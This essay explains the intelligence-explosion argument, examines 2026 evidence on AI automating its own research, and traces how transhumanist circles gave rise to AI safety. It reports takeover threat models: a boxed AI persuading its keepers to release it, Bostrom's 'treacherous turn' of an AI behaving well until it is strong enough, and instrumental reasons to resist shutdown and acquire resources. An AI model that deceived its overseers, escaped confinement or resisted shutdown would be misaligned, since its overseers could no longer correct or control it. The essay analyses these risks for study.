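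No machine will become infinitely intelligent, because matter, energy and the speed of light are all limited. If an equation predicts infinite intelligence, it leaves out something that must eventually stop the growth. Thorstad gives the example of a 1960 population model that fitted past growth well but projected an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at about 11 billion. Chalmers replies to this kind of objection that physical limits may lie far above the human level, so intelligence could still increase a thousandfold before reaching them.

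Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the same idea as a fraction, with the growth rate of intelligence equal to "optimization power" divided by "recalcitrance". Optimization power is design effort adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. If the machines do the designing, optimization power rises in proportion to their intelligence, so constant recalcitrance gives *p* = 1. To get *p* = 0.5, recalcitrance would have to double each time intelligence quadrupled, and to get *p* = 1.5 it would have to halve.

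Thorstad reports a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth requires improvements to get easier as machines advance. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement. Programmers might, for instance, quickly simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, and an AI trained on a small database could learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long enough. The move from a small database to a great library, for example, can happen only once.

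Economists who study research often describe returns with a different number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. If AIs do all the research, at a rate proportional to the quality of the software, then *p* = 2 − 1/*r*. An *r* of two-thirds gives *p* = 0.5, an *r* of 1 gives *p* = 1, and an *r* of 2 gives *p* = 1.5. Growth therefore speeds up in percentage terms only if *r* is above 1. Researchers can estimate *r* from past research, but nobody can measure *p* directly.

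### One laboratory or the whole economy?

The equation has a single *I*, as if all the world's machines improved together. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks debating this assumption on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single project might suddenly leave everyone else behind.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter summarises Hanson's figures in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and has doubled every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Growth became about 280 times faster with farming, then 60 times faster again with industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, and Hutter gives Hanson's own estimate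 as monthly or possibly weekly.

Hanson's position is therefore gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. But many people and companies would share the growth, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, because they could buy, copy or trade one another's inventions. Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, so no small team could gather enough of them to overtake the rest of the world.

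Yudkowsky replied that economic history was a poor guide because nearly the same human brain had done all the inventing, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would become better at rewriting it. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, less than one more to split. Chalmers's shrinking series behaves like that, since each gain causes another only half as large. The Chicago reactor reached an average of 1.0006, and its power doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could cross a similar threshold and pull far ahead before its rivals could copy it.

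Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He took this as evidence that a modest improvement in design could produce an enormous gain in ability. Hanson thought the decisive change was that people could share what they learned and build on it. If so, the example supports Hanson's view, because the gains came from large groups and took many thousands of years.

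Hanson went further in his comment on Chalmers, arguing that culture and rising IQ scores would eventually produce superintelligence anyway, so the conclusion was too weak to be significant. Chalmers answered that the timing made the conclusion significant. IQ scores had risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add only 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people more intelligent than anyone now alive, but they would not be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

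AI's development since 2008 has been more like what Hanson described in some ways. Large language models needed vast amounts of human knowledge and very expensive computers, and rival companies have built systems of similar ability. Yudkowsky was more accurate about the value of a general method, since one kind of model learned many skills that programmers had once tried to build separately. But his main claim is about machines that do most of their own research, so a period in which people still directed the work is a weak test of it.

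### Faster minds and better minds

Another route to runaway growth does not require machines that think better than people. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of research, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total approaches four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. In the growth equation, this corresponds to a *p* of 2.

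Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and separates it from an intelligence explosion, although the two could happen together. Vinge had similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which exceeds human thought only in speed, from "strong" superhumanity. To show why speed might not be enough, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

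Hutter argues that computing speed could rise enormously without anyone observing an increase in intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world. If everything in that world speeds up by the same factor, life feels no different to them, because their clocks and conversations speed up too. People outside would see activity that soon became too fast to follow. It might eventually look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

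This works only if the virtual world is sealed off. A mind that dealt with factories still running at their old speed would clearly notice the speed-up, because it would wait longer and longer for everything outside.

The distinction between speed and quality also matters less for research than Vinge's example of the dog suggests. A dog could never work out how to rewire its brain, however long it had, but human researchers can already improve AI systems, so human-level minds with thousands of years to work might well learn to build better minds. Chalmers argues that even if intelligence grew only a little, a large increase in speed would produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

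We also can't infer much from the speed of the process about how it would affect people. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. People could watch an inward explosion from a safe distance, but they would have to compete with an outward one for resources, and he expects that they would lose.

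### Harder ideas and slower factories

Thorstad gives the fullest case against the growth in intelligence that an explosion requires. He grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence but argues that they would not then improve fast enough for long enough. Since such sustained growth would be extraordinary, he thinks its advocates must supply extraordinary evidence.

One of Thorstad's objections is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In a 2022 study he cites, the computing power used for chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling grew exponentially, while performance in each field improved only linearly. Chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-millionfold increase, and Thorstad doubts that anyone wants to say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

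The comparison between chess ratings and transistor counts depends on the units. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means that the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred times. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had noticed the general problem that a change of scale can make the same progress look explosive or slow. Neither a chess rating nor a transistor count measures how much more research a better machine can do, which is the useful question.

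Thorstad argues more directly that research has diminishing returns. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Researchers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their efforts, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Thorstad argues that good ideas would be equally hard for AI researchers to find.

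That is probably true, but whether there would be an explosion depends on whether machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AIs did all the work and ran twice as fast after every doubling, each doubling would take only 57 per cent as long as the last, and growth would explode despite the diminishing returns. Drug research is different because a new medicine does not make chemists think faster.

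The calculation assumes that research consists entirely of thinking, so Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks applies to it. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instant and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories, specialised equipment and electricity. AIs might speed up some of these steps, but Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them would become thousands of times faster overnight.

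Bottlenecks may slow an intelligence explosion without making it harmless. A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. People would also have strong reasons to work on whatever step was slowing the rest. And machines could progress for a while without waiting for factories to make new chips, by improving the software that runs on existing ones. Thorstad suggests that programmers may already be close to the best possible algorithms, but he gives no evidence for this, and the human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that there is still room for improvement.

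Software research also depends on hardware. To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes time on a limited number of chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They could also learn to choose better experiments or get more from small ones, but no philosophical argument can determine how much that would help.

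## Does the evidence show AI speeding up its own development?

For decades nobody could test the argument for an intelligence explosion, because AI did too little AI research to measure. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of their research their own systems do. Based on these figures, AI now appears to do a large share of the work. The evidence that it has made research as a whole much faster is weaker, and the best estimate so far is that the speed-up does not yet sustain itself.

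People use "recursive self-improvement" for three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
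|---|---|
| AI does much of the work | AI completes a large share of research tasks, and someone competent has checked the results |
| AI makes research faster | The same number of people and chips produce more progress in a year |
| The speed-up feeds itself | Each new model speeds up research enough to bring the next gain sooner, without extra people or chips |

AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its progress if writing code was not what limited that progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that growing AI participation does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a strict test for such a process. Each system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next gain takes less effort or the same effort brings a bigger gain. This must continue from one system to the next.

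### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a longer program isn't necessarily better. People also have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this has become the constraint.

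Anthropic's other measure is more relevant. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise only at a high level. According to Chan and colleagues, this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own work. If the ratings are too generous by the same amount each month, the 26 per cent is too high but most of the rise is real. The share could also rise because staff give Claude jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, in which case people might be doing as much work as before.

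OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Chan and colleagues note that the company's GPT-6 model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

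OpenAI's researchers use the systems heavily. A chart from the company's report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean faster research, though, because a researcher can spend $600 on attempts that fail.

In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) drew lessons from four attempts at autonomous research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these attempts showed weaknesses both in choosing ideas worth pursuing ("taste") and in carrying them out. Four attempts are too few to show how often such weaknesses matter.

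Other evidence on research judgement is more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than main conferences. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview against human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, and the model did better 64 per cent of the time. Claude models from 2025 did so 50 per cent of the time.

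### Faster tasks and faster progress

Anthropic has also tested how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. *When AI builds itself*, the company's June 2026 essay, reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with an early model to about 52 times with a later one. Yet the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, finds no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress.

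Both can be true, because a program can become 52 times faster only if it was very inefficient to begin with, and experts have already spent years on the code that trains the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. A kernel that is already 50 per cent efficient can become at most twice as fast.

METR tested AI on code that people had already improved, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, the contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further one per cent improvement took them roughly 16 hours of work. METR then had six AI models start from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham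 and Shetty (2026) compare such systems to an apple-picking robot that reaches only the low branches, which makes it very useful in a fresh orchard but much less so in one that people have already picked.

Faster workers also do not speed up progress by the same factor, because research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs.

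Nobody knows how much the wait for experiments holds progress back. Staff whom Anthropic surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card said Claude made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this and guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough. It also interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that about an eightfold acceleration would be needed. The last column of the table shows how much a genuine fourfold speed-up of labour would accelerate progress under each estimate, assuming that progress rises with a fixed power of the speed of labour.

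| Estimate | Speed-up in labour needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.3 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 times | 1.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times as fast |

The fourfold figure is probably too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would make progress 14 to 35 per cent faster on these estimates. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought the tools had helped. Those tools are now badly out of date, but people have probably not become better at judging their own productivity since.

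A sudden acceleration in AI's abilities would be more direct evidence, and one has occurred. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number, began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. But AI wrote no more than a few per cent of Anthropic's code until months later, so automated research is unlikely to have caused the change. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more training by trial and error. A separate analysis by Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Another measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models.

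Two Anthropic releases in quick succession in early 2026 revived the question of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought they might be, but that it was too early to tell. He noted that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

### How strong the loop would have to be

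Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

- **The return to research** is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the number is about 1.
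- **The gain in capability** is how much better algorithms raise AI's score on the Epoch index. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, which makes the number 6.5.
- **The gain in research effort** is how much each extra point on the index adds to research. Almost no direct evidence exists for this number.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so each extra index point would have to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

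To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, it rose by about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold rise.

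At 9 per cent, the loop has a little over half the strength needed to sustain itself. A 10 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to another of about 5.6 per cent, then one of about 3.2 per cent, and so on, until the effect died away. At 15 per cent, each improvement would produce another just as large. The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also unconvinced that an explosion has begun, and reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

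The 9 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low as an average for the period. The calculation assumes the fourfold claim is accurate and equates staff productivity with the productivity of the whole research effort, which also depends on chips. It also combines a survey about one model with the index score of another. But an average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

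The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they list puts the growth at tenfold across the whole process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, that would cut the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, as another estimate suggests for the largest models, the threshold would be about 18 per cent. In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

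Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a brief acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would fall by only about half, and nearly all the remaining cost would come from the other process. Progress might also stay narrow, with AI becoming very good at tasks whose answers computers can check, including much of the work of optimising algorithms, and improving far more slowly at everything else.

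Revenue from AI also funds its development. Companies earn more from better models, buy more chips with the money, and use them to train better models again. This loop could speed up progress even if the feedback loop between AI and algorithms stayed weak, but it would be slower because people have to build the chips and power stations.

AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

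### What might happen after full automation

Chan and colleagues accept that the loop has not reached the threshold but argue that it is probably getting close. Their paper, published on 28 September 2026, has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks. Much of its evidence on automation comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies of two other co-authors, Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark respectively.

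Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers a company could run if AI did all the work at expert level and cost no more to run than it does now. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. Chan and colleagues allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low.

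Progress would then accelerate if the returns to research, *r*, were above 1. An earlier study of three areas of AI research estimated *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9. Using an average of the study's results (an exponent *p* of about 1.4 in the growth equation), Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first would take 4.5 months, the second 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than today.

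The result is based on limited data. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The earlier study counted researchers using the author lists of papers, and it covers years when computing power was also growing fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress it attributes to research may have come from the extra chips. If so, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

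The calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers would make discoveries come about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the rate of discovery, and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. On the other hand, the estimate could be too long because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, even though millions of new researchers might speed up the first doubling.

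Training time is a harder problem, because a large training run can take three months or more. An AI system that needed a new run for every improvement could never double its quality in two weeks. Companies can improve an existing model more quickly with further training, but nobody knows how much improvement this can bring. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the time each round of improvement takes has a pivotal role that others have neglected. He finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

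Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for the largest models and for the experiments by the same proportion. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, as they already do for some questions, computing power is a much less serious obstacle.

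### Forecasts from inside the industry

People who work on AI often expect it to take over its own development soon. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. In a pilot survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Clark and the survey respondents were forecasting different things, and the survey predates most of the automation described above.

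In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, and that people might lose control of them. Common Dreams reports that the post prompted new calls to slow AI development. Wang may know of unpublished results, but his post is a forecast and gives no measurements of AI speeding up its own development.

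He was reacting to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when Common Dreams reported the claim. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, where testing an idea doesn't require waiting three months for a training run.

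## How did a transhumanist concern become the field of AI safety?

In the 1990s, many people who took an intelligence explosion seriously discussed it on the Extropy Institute's mailing list, and some of them wanted it to happen as soon as possible. A few later decided that a superintelligent machine might not care about people. They founded institutes, ran discussion forums and wrote a widely read book, and their ideas reached founders and funders of the companies that now lead AI. AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, owes much of its early growth to this circle. Most of the field's methods came from machine learning and computer security.

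### "As fast as possible"

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the extropians' list. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Two weeks later another member of the list asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure of himself. He argued in reply that superhuman minds, which he called Powers, would be good. People want most things for the sake of something else, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue to stop an itch. If we keep asking why, we reach goals that evolution or our upbringing gave us without any justification. A mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself, and such a goal would be valid for everyone. Yudkowsky concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He also warned against building in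 anything like the Laws of Robotics, because it might backfire.

The argument works only if a self-justifying goal exists and would override whatever goals the machine started with. Yudkowsky mentioned the second condition but gave no reason to expect that a machine would meet it. A machine built to make steel might understand that nothing justifies making steel and still carry on, because it would see the lack of justification as a fault only if it already cared about justification.

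Yudkowsky soon gave up half of his conclusion. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". They might do it for efficiency, even if people were no threat to them. He still wanted the singularity, and wrote that the odds of these outcomes could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent without much affecting his commitment.

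Extropians had used the word "singularitarian" since 1991 for someone who believed in the concept of a singularity, but it came to mean someone who worked to bring one about. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the technologies and resources this would take and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in July 2000, and at first he hoped it would make superintelligence arrive sooner.

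### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

Within a year, Yudkowsky was treating kindness as something engineers would have to design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separated the task of building a human-level or superhuman mind from the question of whether that mind would benefit the world. He expected AI psychology to differ from human psychology in ways that depended on its designers' decisions. He proposed that an AI should treat its programmers' description of its goals as evidence of what they meant, so that it would welcome correction.

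He had not yet admitted that his earlier argument was wrong. In the autobiographical essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes his 2001 self as "fighting a rearguard action against the truth". Whenever someone challenged his strategy, he repaired it and found new reasons for the same plan. He also fell back on the argument that governments can't easily ban a new technology. If that is true, somebody will probably build the technology, but it doesn't follow that the result will be safe.

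He says he finally saw the mistake when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Natural selection is an example. It has no concern for what it produces, which includes eyes and wings but also wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. A superintelligence would be a far more powerful process of this kind, and its power would make it better at reaching its target without making that target morally better.

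Yudkowsky says his memory of those years has faded, so the dated messages are a better guide to the order of events than his later essays. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky, 2017) also presents the essays as an illustration of irrational belief, so they may make the story neater than it was. But the messages support the main point. From 1996 to 1998 he was certain that superhuman minds would be ethical, and in 2001 he was working out how to make them so. He still expected an intelligence explosion and hoped for its benefits.

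The institute's purpose changed with him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say the institute aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### From mailing lists to Oxford

By 2001 Yudkowsky was also running his own mailing list, SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how much future technology a person could contemplate without alarm. In 2002 he used volunteers from the list to test Vinge's fear that a confined machine could talk its way out. Yudkowsky played the machine by typed chat, and the volunteer had to keep refusing to release him for at least two hours. The first two volunteers let him out. He later played three more games for money and lost two. He never published the conversations, so outsiders cannot judge what persuaded the three volunteers who released him,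 and five games between humans are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog on which he and Robin Hanson later debated the intelligence explosion. He moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. The site was mainly about how to reason better, which attracted readers who had never heard of extropianism. RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* says that many members shared his interests in transhumanism, AI, the singularity and cryonics. RationalWiki is hostile to LessWrong and gives no numbers, but discussions on LessWrong itself support the general claim.

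Bostrom gave these ideas an academic home in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, seven years after co-founding the World Transhumanist Association. Drexler eventually joined Sandberg and Armstrong there. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the 2013 book of the blog debate, lists Hanson as a research associate of the institute. The institute studied existential risk in general, along with human enhancement and the ethics of the far future. It closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with the university's Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from raising money and hiring.

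Most transhumanists did not join this project, and some thought it mistaken. In January 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then the Singularity Institute's director, began a published exchange with Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) starts from beliefs the two shared: involuntary death is bad and avoidable with the right technology, technology can enhance people, and humanity is on a risky course. They still disagreed about how dangerous Goertzel's work was. Transhumanism therefore cannot by itself explain the fear of AI, which also depended on claims about how machines' goals would work.

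### Intelligence without kindness

Bostrom called the first of these claims the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he gives the example of an AI that could have a great deal of this skill even though its only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

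The thesis depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes wisdom about what is worth doing can deny that the sand counter is intelligent, but the machine would be just as good at achieving its goal and no less dangerous. The thesis could also hold even if there are moral facts, because a machine could know them and not act on them.

Yudkowsky had argued about a similar case with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that intelligent machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then value it. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes Hibbard's reply that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do,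 so no molecular picture would fool it.

Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligent machine would not mistake a picture of a happy person for a real one. But a machine can know what its designers meant and still pursue what they trained it to value. If its training examples never distinguished a happy person from a good picture of one, it could learn to value either. Later research also cast doubt on his confidence that machines would recognize things accurately. From 2013 on, researchers found that image classifiers that did very well on ordinary photographs could be fooled by changes too small for people to see. Other researchers made images that looked like static to people but that a classifier labelled with near certainty as familiar objects.

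Under the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine with a dangerous goal is possible, but how likely people are to build one is a separate question. Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) concentrates on that question. He complained that nobody had written the institute's argument down clearly, so he reconstructed it. In his version, an advanced AI without a provably safe design would probably improve very fast. It would then probably end up too far from human values to keep people around, because the vast majority of possible designs are. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense but rejected the premises.

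He had good reason to question the argument about most possible designs, because engineers choose and test what they build rather than picking a design at random. Today's language models also learn from human writing, so they start with detailed information about what people value. This makes them less likely to be indifferent to human life than a randomly chosen design would be. It doesn't ensure that their goals match their makers' intentions, because human writing also describes human vices.

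### Why a harmless goal might be dangerous

The other claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that some aims are usually useful whatever an agent's final goal is. This explains why a sand counter might hurt people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care, because it can't win games while it is off. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky had already raised the last of these in his 1998 remark about spare atoms.

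A simple model shows why so many goals lead to the same choices. Suppose there are *n* possible outcomes and a machine's goal ranks them at random. If a choice keeps *k* of them available, the top-ranked outcome is among them with probability *k*/*n*.

| Choice | Outcomes still within reach, out of 100 | Chance that the favourite is among them |
|---|---|---|
| Accept being switched off | 1 | 1% |
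| Stay on with few resources | 10 | 10% |
| Stay on and acquire more resources | 100 | 100% |

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. The percentages depend on how one counts outcomes and on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely. A machine whose training made it value obeying a shutdown command would rank being switched off very highly, so the model would not apply to it. The argument gives a reason to expect trouble if designers do nothing, which is roughly what Omohundro claimed.

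Limiting the goal may not help much. Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check after making them. This assumes that the AI is designed to pursue even tiny gains in probability. One that needed to be only 99 per cent sure might stop, although it might still reach that level by drastic means.

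### A book and three companies

*Superintelligence* joined these ideas to Good's intelligence explosion. It argued that if one project's AI pulls far ahead of all its rivals, has a goal that nobody intended, and has reasons to gather resources and avoid being stopped, the likely result is an existential catastrophe. Each step is open to challenge, and the first depends on the disputed claims about speed. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn". An AI too weak to resist its makers would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough, so good behaviour during testing might not be evidence of good goals. He divided the proposed remedies into those that limit what an AI can do, such as confinement, and those that shape its goals.

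By then people who knew these ideas had started to found companies. Shane Legg, who had taken part in discussions on SL4, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. That summer he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference. Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, became one of DeepMind's first investors. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease.

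Bostrom's book influenced the founders of OpenAI more directly. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman praised it in a February 2015 blog post, and thanked Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei for reading drafts of the post. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. Amodei joined it in 2016 and left to co-found Anthropic in 2021.

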